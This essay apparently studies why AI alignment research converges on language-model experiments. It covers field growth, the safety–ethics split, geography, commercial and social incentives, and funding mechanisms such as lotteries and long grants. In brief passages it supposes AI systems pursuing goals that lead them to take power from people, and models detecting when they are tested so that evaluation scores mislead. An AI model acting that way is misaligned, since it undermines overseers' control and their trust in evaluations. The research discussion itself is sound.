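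The same history records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year. Many had one to five people and worked on interpretability, AI security or monitoring the reasoning that models write out. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also shows a busy year, with 15 new technical organisations, but six of them work on interpretability. All six would face a serious problem if nobody could reliably read a model's intentions from its internal activity.

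An approach can also disappear from lists of safety research because it succeeded. Researchers interested in safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. By the forum author's count, papers on it and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was a standard way to train commercial chatbots. A list that no longer treats it as a safety agenda would seem to show less variety, although far more people use the method now.

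### How separate are safety and ethics?

The most visible division in research on making AI behave well is between AI safety and AI ethics. To measure it, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. About 45% of these matched only safety terms, 46% matched only ethics terms, and the rest matched both.

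Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers together, using the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found a homophily of 83.1%, so about 17% of the links joined a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. If safety researchers have a share p of all the link ends, the homophily expected from random pairing is p² + (1 − p)². The published percentages imply that p is about 0.553, which gives

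0.553² + 0.447² ≈ 51%

Random pairing would therefore make about 49% of links cross the divide, nearly three times as many as Roytburg and Miller found.

This comparison exaggerates the separation, because the labels and the links come from the same papers. If two people have each written only two papers, both together, they will always receive the same label, whatever the papers are about, so their link will always count as within one field. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random to test their result, but this doesn't remove the problem. A fairer test would label people by their earlier papers and then look at who they wrote with later.

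It is also unclear how the calculation handles people who work on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller class 51% of the 4,564 authors as mixed, but their homophily figures are consistent with each other only if everyone linked is counted on a single side. They can't have used only authors who worked entirely on one side, because two such people from opposite sides could never have written a paper together. Most likely, they assigned mixed authors to whichever side they work on more, which would make someone who divides their time almost equally look like a specialist.

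Their best-known claim about bridges between the fields is poor evidence that the link between safety and ethics is unusually fragile. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections. The detailed results are about authors, and show that the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the shortest coauthor chains from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. With the safety and ethics labels randomly shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people hold almost any network of coauthors together.

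Another of their results suggests that ethics researchers are only loosely connected to one another. Within five steps from coauthor to coauthor, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so on average an ethics researcher can reach a slightly larger share of safety researchers than of other ethics researchers.

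Ethics and safety researchers seem to pay little attention to each other's field in print. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field. Only 59 of their 3,555 papers combine the two substantially. Those papers are about three times as likely to discuss moral reasoning as papers that never mention the other field, and none deals with robustness against attacks. The totals for these rare categories are approximate, because a language model scored the papers and its scores at first matched the researchers' own only moderately.

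### Healthy variety or harmful isolation?

Some of this distance exists because people mean different things by alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals. The first is that a system reliably does what its developers intend. The second is that it does not create or worsen harmful social trends, which depends on how people use it as well as on the model. The third, which is the oldest use of the phrase "AI alignment", is that a very capable system does not pursue goals that lead it to take power from people.

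Jha and colleagues argue that progress towards one ideal can set back another. Many researchers who worry about misinformation would welcome a model that makes fewer things up. Someone who worries about AI takeover might object unless the model came with new safeguards, because the same improvement makes it more competent, and therefore more dangerous if it has bad goals.

Safety and ethics researchers mostly work on different problems, which limits how much the split between them can help either field. Most ethics researchers are not trying to prevent an AI takeover, and most safety researchers are not trying to make hiring software fair. If every safety researcher shared a mistake about how a takeover might happen, ethics researchers would be unlikely to have a replacement plan. They could criticize the existing plans, but they would need to read the safety papers first, and most ethics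 papers don't mention safety research.

The separation does more harm on problems that the fields share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list several, including unreliable benchmarks and the difficulty of learning what people value. Two groups working separately on these problems could use their independence to check each other's results, but so far they seem to do little of this.

### Where the work is done

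*There should be more AI safety hubs* names San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the cities with most of the people in AI safety, but doesn't give each city's share. One survey of alignment researchers asked where they lived, but its organisers published only a comparison between people in urban or semi-urban areas and everyone else.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 67 active technical organisations with about 604 full-time staff. Assigning each organisation's staff to its main office gives an estimate of 47% in the San Francisco Bay Area and 20% in London, with another 12% in organisations that are scattered or hard to place. The estimate is rough because several of the larger organisations, such as Google DeepMind, have safety staff in more than one city.

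Article counts give a very different picture. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies, counted English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 that it classified as *AI safety*.

| Place | Staff of dedicated technical organisations, 2025 | Articles on AI safety in a broad sense, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 21% |
| United Kingdom | 24% | 4% |
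| Continental Europe | 3% | 9% (Germany, France and Italy alone) |
| China | 2% | 12% |
| Rest of Asia | under 1% | 6% (India and Japan alone) |
| Canada | 2% | 3% |

Much of the difference comes from definitions. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* includes algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, so its "AI safety" is far wider than alignment. Many of its articles also lack author affiliations, which lowers every country's share. The staff list, by contrast, is incomplete. Its author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, and a commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that many Chinese groups were missing. The commenter also said the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the ten listed.

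Neither column gives China's share of alignment research in the narrow sense. The 2% is almost certainly too low, since it comes from a single group at Peking University. The 12% covers too many subjects but leaves out work published only in Chinese, and ETO advises particular care with its figures on China. Research in the broad field is spreading to new countries. Between 2019 and 2024, the annual number of articles grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and about 1,500% in India.

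The full-time specialists are therefore closer to a geographic "monoculture" than the wider literature is. About two thirds of them work for organisations based in two metropolitan areas, where most of the organisations that try to prevent an AI takeover are also based.

### Do places differ in approach?

*There should be more AI safety hubs* says that the British and Bay Area communities already have distinct identities and priorities, and that debate between them improves the work of both. It gives no examples, but the staff list offers some support. Organisations that mainly evaluate models employ 48% of the listed staff in Britain and 11% in the Bay Area. Those that mainly work on interpretability employ none in Britain and 34% in the Bay Area.

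Two large employers account for most of this contrast. The UK AI Security Institute has 50 of Britain's 143 listed staff, and a government body naturally evaluates other people's models. Anthropic has 40 of the Bay Area's 285, and the list puts all of them under interpretability, although the company does much else. Google DeepMind also works on interpretability in London, but the list puts it under miscellaneous research. The difference may come more from who employs people than from any local way of thinking.

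London and Berkeley also share a training system. MATS, a 12-week research programme with offices in both cities, had trained more than 450 researchers by the time it advertised its ninth round. More than 200 of its graduates worked at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. MATS has many different mentors, and its graduates don't all think alike. But Chicago economics kept its approach partly by training its own students for years, and London and Berkeley have no comparable local training that sets their researchers apart.

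Some groups outside the main centres have a more recognisable approach. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to develop what he calls "Scientist AI". Such a system would build models of the world and estimate how likely various claims are, without pursuing goals of its own. Developers could use it for research or to check the actions of other AI systems. AI control researchers try to contain a model that may have dangerous goals, whereas LawZero hopes to avoid giving it goals. The approach could fail because developers may prefer systems that act to systems that only answer. The Shallow Review found just two publications for this approach, so it is much too early to call LawZero a school.

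The Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) group, a small team in Prague, studies what happens when many people, AI systems and institutions interact. Most alignment research starts with one model and the people who oversee it. Even if every model obeyed its owner, competition between the owners could still lead to results that none of them wanted. Studying these interactions might reveal such problems where tests of single models would not.

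Distance doesn't guarantee a different approach, though. The staff list labels the Peking University group "LLM safety", the same label it uses for groups at MIT and New York University. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of system behind today's chatbots. The label is too broad to show whether the groups would make the same mistakes, but it does show that they study the same kind of AI.

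### Shared expectations and shared models

People who lead work on AI risk disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. *Survey of AI safety* reports the answers of 59 participants in a small summit on existential risk in 2026. Their estimates of the chance that humanity will die out or permanently lose power before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. They also disagreed about how much to spend on preventing takeover by a misaligned system. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while the others leaned clearly towards spending less.

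They agreed much more closely about timing. The survey asked when there would be an even chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. In the comments, a reader contrasted this with a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the middle half of the answers to a similar question ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The questions differed, and AI advanced a great deal between the surveys, so the leaders may have been better informed. But a shared date still affects what people work on, because someone who expects such a system in seven years has good reason to experiment on current models and little reason to begin theoretical work that would take twenty.

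The survey probably understates disagreement in the wider field, because the organisers chose whom to invite. One critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another listed clusters with their own views, including MIRI, Anthropic, academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development.

AI experts in general have more basic disagreements. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 of them and found two broad groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced systems with very different goals will all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Sceptics who have never heard of the idea add less useful variety than those who have studied it and can explain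 why they reject it.

Research methods vary less than topics do. Researchers train models, attack them, study their internals and monitor them, and a few prove theorems. Silva and Oduro found that, whichever method they use, researchers usually judge the result with an automated score. If models could detect when they were being tested, many of those scores would be misleading at the same time, even in groups that had never collaborated.

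The field comes closest to a monoculture in the kind of AI system it studies. Most of the work in the Shallow Review concerns language models or similar neural networks. The counts of safety papers don't record which models the experiments used, but researchers outside AI companies can only look inside models whose developers have released the parameters, so several interpretability groups may be studying the same few models. One small agenda in the review starts from the argument that current methods for reading and steering models assume AI will keep running on the same kind of computation, and may not transfer if it doesn't.

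Studying language models may well be the right choice, since they are the most capable general systems that exist and a method that can't handle them would be of little use now. But it is risky for so much research to depend on this one judgement. Of the review's 772 links, about 110, or one in seven, belong to agendas that would clearly still apply if the first dangerous systems worked in some other way. These include most of the theory, formal guarantees of safety, brain-like designs, and research on reinforcement learning and game theory that does not require a language model. The share of researchers working on such agendas is probably smaller, since nearly all of the several hundred people who do iterative alignment work on language models.

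## Why alignment researchers converge

Early alignment research was mostly mathematics and philosophy, and most of it is now experiments on language models. Researchers may have moved because of what they learned, because AI companies hired them, because they copied the people who trained them, or because funders preferred experiments. A good explanation has to account for why they moved toward experiments and why so few kept working on something else.

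### What language models taught researchers

In the early 2010s, nobody had a general-purpose AI system to experiment on. Anyone who wanted to study how one might go wrong had to reason about idealised agents or use toy programs. Paul Christiano, who had done some of this theoretical work, came to think that people might build human-level AI with roughly the existing methods and no deep new insight into intelligence. He called this possibility "prosaic AGI" (artificial general intelligence). If he was right, researchers could start testing alignment methods on neural networks immediately. He also expected AI to improve gradually, which would give researchers time to learn from each generation of systems.

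Both predictions have held up well. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, agrees in *What just happened?* (2026), although he severely criticises the research that followed. He also quotes a simple argument for experiments from Anthropic's first paper. Anthropic's researchers wrote that people need a good excuse for not tackling a problem directly, and that they no longer had one once capable general systems existed.

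This explains well why experiments began, but not why theory lost ground. The success of language models did not refute the mathematics of idealised agents, and a better theory of agency might help people align a neural network that they don't otherwise understand. Ngo thinks Christiano overlooked this when he contrasted work on existing methods with attempts to understand intelligence, as if that understanding would only be useful for building a different kind of AI from scratch. Ngo began with quite different work and now thinks that agent foundations is making very important progress. He saw the same language models as everyone else, so the evidence did not lead every researcher away from theory.

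Alignment researchers helped make language models the leading kind of AI, so they were not simply adjusting to facts that would have been there anyway. At OpenAI, according to Ngo, Dario Amodei argued for building the larger models GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly because safety researchers needed a model they could talk to about human values. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher there, then moved to DeepMind, whose leaders had expected AI to learn by acting in simulated worlds. Irving persuaded colleagues to take language models seriously and helped start the company's first large one. The two rival companies adopted the same approach partly because one person changed jobs. Both might have adopted it anyway, since Ngo doubts that only OpenAI could have produced such models.

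### What AI companies reward

Ngo mainly criticizes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on people's ratings. Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike, who led much of this work, saw it as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people. Ngo thinks researchers rarely went on to the next step, while the training made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. He makes a similar point about WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Some alignment researchers joined the project because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest, and much of its code later went into ChatGPT.

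Ngo calls this way of working "pragmatic alignment". Its supporters judge a project by how much it would improve the future compared with not doing it. He thinks this reasoning can too easily justify whatever project people already want to do, because the future could go in so many ways that they can nearly always imagine one in which it helps. Money, prestige and closeness to power then influence what they want to do. Ngo includes himself, since prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

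As evidence that people were rationalising, he points out that some of them had defended language models as safer than systems trained by reinforcement learning. But alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic then built larger language models and applied reinforcement learning to them. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the people who made the argument may not have done the training, and someone could sincerely believe that a language model with a little reinforcement learning is safer than a system trained only by reinforcement learning.

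Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defends the work in a reply to Ngo's essay. He argues that researchers have to study simple methods before complicated ones. If they had begun with debate between AI systems, they could not have told whether the arguing improved on human ratings alone. He also does not trust anyone to recognise progress by argument, and thinks practical applications are a good way to find out which insights are real. He thinks things could be much worse, because current models mostly do not cause havoc and write out much of their reasoning in language that people can monitor. Ngo answers that most of this was luck.

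Marks concedes, though, that progress in alignment will almost inevitably make AI more commercially valuable, and that companies can often assign the applied work to researchers with no special interest in safety. He publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his results would help competitors and he would have to argue with colleagues about releasing them. Marks and Ngo mainly disagree about whether the work did more good than harm. Commercial incentives could explain its growth either way, because a company has reason to pay for safety work that improves its products even if it doesn't solve the harder problem.

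Companies also influence what people study by controlling access to models. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger of the University of Montreal says that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models, although some company employees have little more access than academics. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff searched draft papers for unflattering implications, which affected the projects people were willing to start. This is one anonymous account, but the effect is plausible because few people want to work for a year on something they can't publish.

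In a comment on Ngo's essay, Jan Kulveit of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague says that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. He gives his own group as an example. At a retreat in early 2023, it discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write down intermediate steps. The group published none of this and kept studying agents made up of other agents. For about two years afterward, it had trouble keeping staff and finding money, though its funding has grown since 2026. Kulveit suspects that if the group had pursued the ideas from the retreat instead, it would have grown sooner and its members would have become better known.

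Kulveit thinks the beliefs of people in this position slowly shift until the rewarded work seems harmless or even helpful. He doesn't think they knowingly trade safety for money. His explanation is as difficult to test as Wentworth's idea that researchers flinch away from hard problems.

Employers can't be the whole explanation. Researchers at nonprofits and universities also turned to language models, and most of these researchers have no product to improve. Some may hope for a job at an AI company later, but others have criticised those companies for years and still experiment on the same kind of model.

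### Training, trust and imitation

Many of these researchers entered the field by similar routes. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical one, in which a computer science student joins a university club, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and follows debates in online forums about how to do the most good. The student takes a job building language models and keeps up with safety papers through the same forums. Later, the student realises that the community that shaped these decisions also influences companies, universities and governments.

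Ahmed and colleagues studied four activities that hold this community together: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, someone who reads a forecast on a forum may choose a career because of it, then write papers that other newcomers find there. They deliberately studied only this community, so their work doesn't show that the community is more closed than other research fields.

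Newcomers also have to judge which published results to trust. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone. If independent checks are rare, newcomers have to decide which results to build on partly by who produced them, which draws them towards the topics of well-known groups.

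Personal connections matter in hiring too. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take somebody he already knows than to check a stranger. Researchers must also win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, where many of them publish, and a professional job in alignment is not enough. People who expect dangerous AI soon have reason to value the time these habits save, but the habits also favour people who think in familiar ways.

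One commenter on Ngo's essay says that AI control spread through imitation. Redwood Research took up control for reasons partly specific to its own situation. Junior researchers then copied the experiments without fully understanding those reasons, and in the commenter's opinion many wasted their time. The commenter blames small grants and training programmes that expect people to start building something by the third day. Six weeks of reading might have led newcomers to better projects, but they may have feared their mentors' disapproval.

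Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal computations in detail, may have spread in a similar way. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complain that mechanistic interpretability researchers rediscover methods from their older field. Two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, explained why their colleagues joined in anyway: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Their joke includes both social ties and money, which are hard to separate in practice.

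Training programmes supply the field with people. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours* reports that 78% of MATS graduates work in alignment and that Anthropic hired more than 40% of its own fellows. These figures are second-hand, and they don't show whether the programmes changed anyone's mind. To find out, researchers would need to know what people wanted to study when they applied and whether they kept their mentor's topic afterwards.

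Social ties also can't explain why the field moved towards language models in particular. Forums can spread any idea, and in the early 2010s they spread theories of idealised agents. Imitation can explain why so many people moved together, but something else must have determined what they moved towards.

### Did the money come first?

If funders had set the direction, their money would probably have arrived before the research. The forum history of AI safety described earlier compares grants on each topic with the number of matching arXiv papers, and its author concludes that money and research attention rarely arrive together.

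| Topic | Recorded grants | Research activity |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | About $1 million in all | 69 papers in 2021, 657 in 2025 |
| Evaluations | None before 2024, then about $97 million, mostly from governments | Specialist organisations appeared in 2022 and 2023 |
| AI control | Millions of dollars a year to Redwood from 2021 | A formal agenda by 2023 |
| AI governance | $0.4 million in 2018, $18.4 million in 2023 | Fewer papers than the money would predict |

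Interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict at the field's average number of papers per dollar. However, the grants leave out salaries at AI companies, and Anthropic was paying an interpretability team from its early years. Researchers seem to have gone ahead without waiting for grants, but an employer may already have been paying them.

The order of events for AI control is also misleading. The history counts grants to Redwood from 2021 as money for control, two years before it records a formal control agenda. The funder may have backed a group of people without knowing what they would end up studying. If so, the funder made the agenda possible without choosing it.

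Agent foundations has more grant money than one would expect from its number of papers, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that theorists lacked funding. But the history counts only papers on arXiv, and theorists often publish on forums. Papers can also appear before their topic has a settled name, so a keyword search finds them late or not at all.

Even perfect dates would not establish what caused researchers to converge. Researchers may change topic in the hope of a grant they haven't yet received. A funder can have a large influence by turning down unfashionable proposals, which a list of grants would not show. A funder and a researcher may also both respond to the same event, such as the release of ChatGPT, without either following the other. The history is evidence against the idea that researchers simply went wherever the largest grants were, but it is little evidence about subtler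 influence.

### Programmes that looked for different thinkers

If the field converges because it recruits similar people, recruiting different ones should produce different research. Conjecture's Refine programme tried this in 2022. Its organiser believed that alignment was hard enough to need many ways of framing the problem, and that most of the variety came from the few researchers who work on basic concepts.

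Refine's five participants produced ideas, but the organiser concluded that none of the work was radically new. *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* lists posts on the order in which AI systems might reach certain capabilities, on levels of goals, and on tying a model's internal representations to human ones. At that stage the organiser wanted participants to generate and revise ideas, and left clear writing for later. The posts' subjects would not have been unusual elsewhere on the forum, which is consistent with the organiser's conclusion.

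That verdict may be too harsh. Someone who had discussed the programme with the organiser thought new directions would be rare even in a perfectly run programme, and that a variation on an existing approach was the most likely kind of success. Suppose one participant in 20 would find a radically new direction. A group of five would then have a 77% chance of finding none (0.95^5), so we can't tell from Refine's result whether the programme was bad or just unlucky. The same person also thought three months was clearly too short.

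Conjecture planned no second round of Refine. Its organiser said that fully pursuing the original goal would take more effort, and that MATS was already expanding conceptual research and seemed open to adopting some of Refine's ideas. The decision was sensible for a small company, but if every organiser of an unusual programme reasons this way, most newcomers will end up in the same training system.

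PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) looked for researchers from fields that study intelligence in nature and society, and held its first summer fellowship in 2022. Two teams used dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time, to study agents and their goals. Some fellows submitted papers to academic journals or conferences, but much of the work was still unpublished when the organisers reviewed the programme.

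Nora and Dusan ran a second round in 2023. After the third, in 2024, clem acs, one of the organisers, reported continued success in attracting and developing senior academics. So Refine's shortage of outsiders was probably due in part to where it advertised. But an experienced biologist who enters the field still has to learn what alignment researchers regard as the problem, and may absorb their assumptions in the process.

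Many outsiders probably rule themselves out before any programme reaches them. One person involved with effective altruist student groups complained that students without a background in mathematics or machine learning got the impression they should avoid technical safety work. The careers guide they were likely to read listed existing research agendas but did not mention starting a new one.

A more recent retreat, AFFINE, focused on finding new ways to frame the deepest difficulties of alignment. *AFFINE: a retrospective* describes a typical evening when a participant gets drawn into an argument about active inference and embeddedness. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that explains perception and action as ways of reducing prediction errors, and embeddedness is the fact that an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Alignment theorists had discussed both for years. The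 example shows how naturally people in the field return to familiar ideas when they talk to each other, though new framings may well come from those ideas.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most likely explanation is that capable language models set the field's direction, and jobs and imitation then drew in people who might otherwise have tried something else. The evidence that philanthropic money had a separate effect is weaker. Under all four explanations, most researchers would end up studying language models, so more counts of research topics won't show how much each one contributed.

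Asking researchers for their reasons is not very reliable either. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety researchers to give their own view of the world without deferring to others, but people often can't tell which of their opinions they took from colleagues.

If learning is the main cause of convergence, researchers are likely to abandon an approach that disappoints them even while jobs and grants for it are plentiful. Google DeepMind may have done this when it pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, as Transformer reported. Interpretability was very popular with trainees at the time, so imitation would probably have led DeepMind to do more of it.

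Any influence employers have on researchers' choice of topics should show up when researchers change jobs. A researcher who leaves a company for a nonprofit has the same evidence the day after as the day before. If researchers who make this move tend to drop topics that help products, and those who move the other way tend to take them up, their employers are probably influencing them. One would have to check that they hadn't begun to change topics before they moved.

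A programme such as MATS could measure imitation by comparing applicants who wanted the same mentor but did not all get that mentor. If those who went to another mentor still work on that mentor's topic five years later, early social ties have a lasting effect. If learning matters more, the first mentor's influence should fade as people see more results.

The best test of whether money decides what people study is a sudden change in funding that has nothing to do with research. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed that November. If money does decide, groups that lost this funding should have moved towards the topics that the remaining funders preferred, while similar groups with other funders should have changed less. Ahmed and colleagues observed that the community remained strong after the fund had gone,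 but many of its members could still have changed what they worked on.

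## Which ways of funding and organising science keep independent work alive

Funders and universities decide how long grants last, who reviews them and how researchers team up. Economists and sociologists have studied how these choices affect research, mostly in biomedicine. They usually measure how much scientists publish or how novel their work is, but neither is a measure of independence. Suppose ten laboratories each test a drug on a disease it has never been tested on, and all ten use the same strain of mouse. Every project is novel, but if that strain reacts to drugs differently from people, all ten results will be misleading.

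### Long grants to people

Many American biomedical researchers depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency that usually pays for one project at a time and expects results within a few years. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, instead supports chosen scientists for several years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the careers of scientists under the two systems.

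Because HHMI picks people who are already outstanding, the economists compared its scientists with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to those whose records most resembled those of HHMI's appointees, then compared how each group's work changed after appointment. HHMI's scientists published about 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also wrote more papers that did worse than anything they had published before, as one would expect from people taking bigger risks.

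HHMI's committee may still have spotted promise that publication records don't show. Its appointees also received prestige and generous budgets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a longer grant. The results suggest that scientists with secure funding explore more, as people who blame incentives for convergence would predict. But if all of HHMI's scientists had left their earlier topics for the same fashionable subject, each would have explored something new while the group became less varied.

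Wu and O'Connor favour long grants for a different reason. A laboratory's equipment and expertise largely determine what it can do next, so it can't easily take up a neglected theory when a funder asks. If the last laboratory working on an unpopular approach closes, restarting that work may take years. They would therefore give long-term grants to some laboratories because their approach is unpopular. This would protect independent work more directly than HHMI's method of choosing people with excellent records and letting them decide what to study.

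### How reviewers treat unusual proposals

Scientists without secure funding have to persuade reviewers repeatedly. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition at an American medical school to find out how reviewers react to new ideas. They received 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease and recruited 142 of the school's researchers to judge them. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

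Reviewers scored the proposals nearest their expertise about one point lower than those furthest from it. Because assignment was random, the reviewers' expertise very likely caused this difference. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more of a proposal's flaws.

They measured novelty as the share of a proposal's subject-keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a published paper. A straight-line estimate put the most novel proposals' scores 2.67 points below those of the least novel. This exaggerates the problem for most applicants, because a little more novelty raised the scores of fairly conventional proposals and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth.

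Nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random, so this result is weaker than the one about expertise. It is based on the 689 of 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs for which Boudreau and colleagues had enough information about the applicant. They adjusted for the applicants' publications, the topic and the proposal's format, but they could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average, in which case the reviewers were right to mark them down.

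If the penalty for novelty is a mistake, two common remedies would not help much. Hiding the applicants' names did not prevent it in this competition, and adding reviewers cancels only the errors that reviewers don't share. Suppose each reviewer's score has a typical random error of 1.7 points, and all of them mark an unusual proposal down by one point. Averaging 14 scores shrinks the typical random error to about 0.45 points (1.7/√14), but the proposal's score is still a full point too low. Reviewers from outside the specialty would not fix this either, because they penalised novelty about as much as the specialists did.

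A one-point penalty matters most when money is scarce. Boudreau and colleagues note that the NIH funds fewer than one in six applications, and that scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects that reviewers reject. A bias that reviewers share could end whole lines of work. But keywords can't show whether the abandoned projects were independent of the funded ones, because a new combination of topics may still rely on a common assumption.

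### Lotteries

The microbiologists Fang and Casadevall argue in *Research Funding* (2016) that review panels can't accurately pick out the best proposals. They would have reviewers shortlist the strongest ones and then draw the winners by lot. Wu and O'Connor also favour lotteries when experts disagree about which approaches are promising and the field has time to explore. They suggest that a funder could weight the draw towards approaches reviewers prefer, while still giving the others a chance.

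The British Academy began awarding its Small Research Grants partly by lottery in 2022. These grants pay up to £10,000 for projects in the humanities and social sciences. According to the British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023), experts still check that each application meets a high standard before it enters the draw. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* reports results from four rounds. Non-white scholars submitted 25% of applications and won 19% of awards before the lottery, compared with 35% and 34% afterwards.

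In 2024, a German foundation held a lottery before peer review. It received short outlines of projects to improve higher education from 6,033 people, drew 500 at random to write full proposals, and funded the 152 that reviewers chose. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, found that women received 47% of the awards, compared with 38% in 2022. They also estimated that the whole process cost €4.2 million in working time, and would have cost €13.1 million if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. The draw spared thousands of people from writing a full proposal, which took an applicant and their collaborators about 72 hours.

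Neither funder ran a randomised trial, so other changes between the years may explain part of the results. The German comparison is especially hard to interpret because in 2022 the foundation considered applications first come, first served, which may have put off people who couldn't apply at short notice. The increase in women's share of awards was only just statistically significant. The cost estimate relies on what applicants said they would have done without a lottery.

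Both trials measured who received money, but not whether the projects became more varied. The effect on variety depends partly on whether the lottery comes before or after review. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are unusual, and reviewers let 40 proposals into the draw, only four of them unusual. Even a fair draw will then give unusual proposals an average of 10% of the grants, half their share of the applications. If the draw comes first, as in Germany, unusual proposals are as likely as any others to get through it, but reviewers can then reject them. Wu and O'Connor's weighted lottery would do more for unusual work, as long as reviewers could lower a proposal's chances but not remove it from the draw.

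Even a pure lottery can only select from the proposals people submit. If 95% of applicants rely on the same assumption, about 95% of the winners will too.

### When a leading scientist dies

Some researchers may avoid a subject because a famous scientist dominates it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active between 1975 and 2003. They used software that compares the words and keywords of papers to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, and matched these with subfields whose eminent scientists had lived. The two groups had grown at similar rates before the deaths, which makes the later differences easier to interpret.

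After a star died, their former coauthors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the matched subfields, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Coauthors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the net effect was a rise of about 5%, too small to distinguish clearly from no change. The mix of authors changed much more than the number of papers. Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

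Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living star scientists had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. After a star died, the star's collaborators could still discourage newcomers, and fewer outsiders entered fields where those collaborators formed a close group, shared a narrow set of methods, or held positions that let them influence funding and publication.

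This is better evidence about independence than a count of new keywords, because the newcomers had never worked with the star and had learned from different papers, so they are less likely to have inherited the star's mistakes. But citations don't show that the newcomers were right, and their old subfields may have lost some variety when they moved. A funder could seek the same benefit without waiting for a star to die, for example by reserving some grants for people who have never worked with a subject's leading figures, though the study didn't test such a rule. Azoulay and colleagues also caution against applying their results to fields with a different structure. Alignment research may be such a field, because it is small and has only a handful of prominent groups.

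### Small teams

A funder can also divide the same people among more projects. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They concluded that small teams open new directions more often than large teams, which more often develop existing ones.

Their measure of disruption uses later citations. If a paper replaces the work it built on, later authors should cite the paper and stop citing its sources. Let a be the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, b the number that cite both it and its sources, and c the number that cite only the sources. Then

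disruption = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

If a is 6, b is 2 and c is 12, the score is 4/20, or 0.2. It would be 1 if everyone had forgotten the sources.

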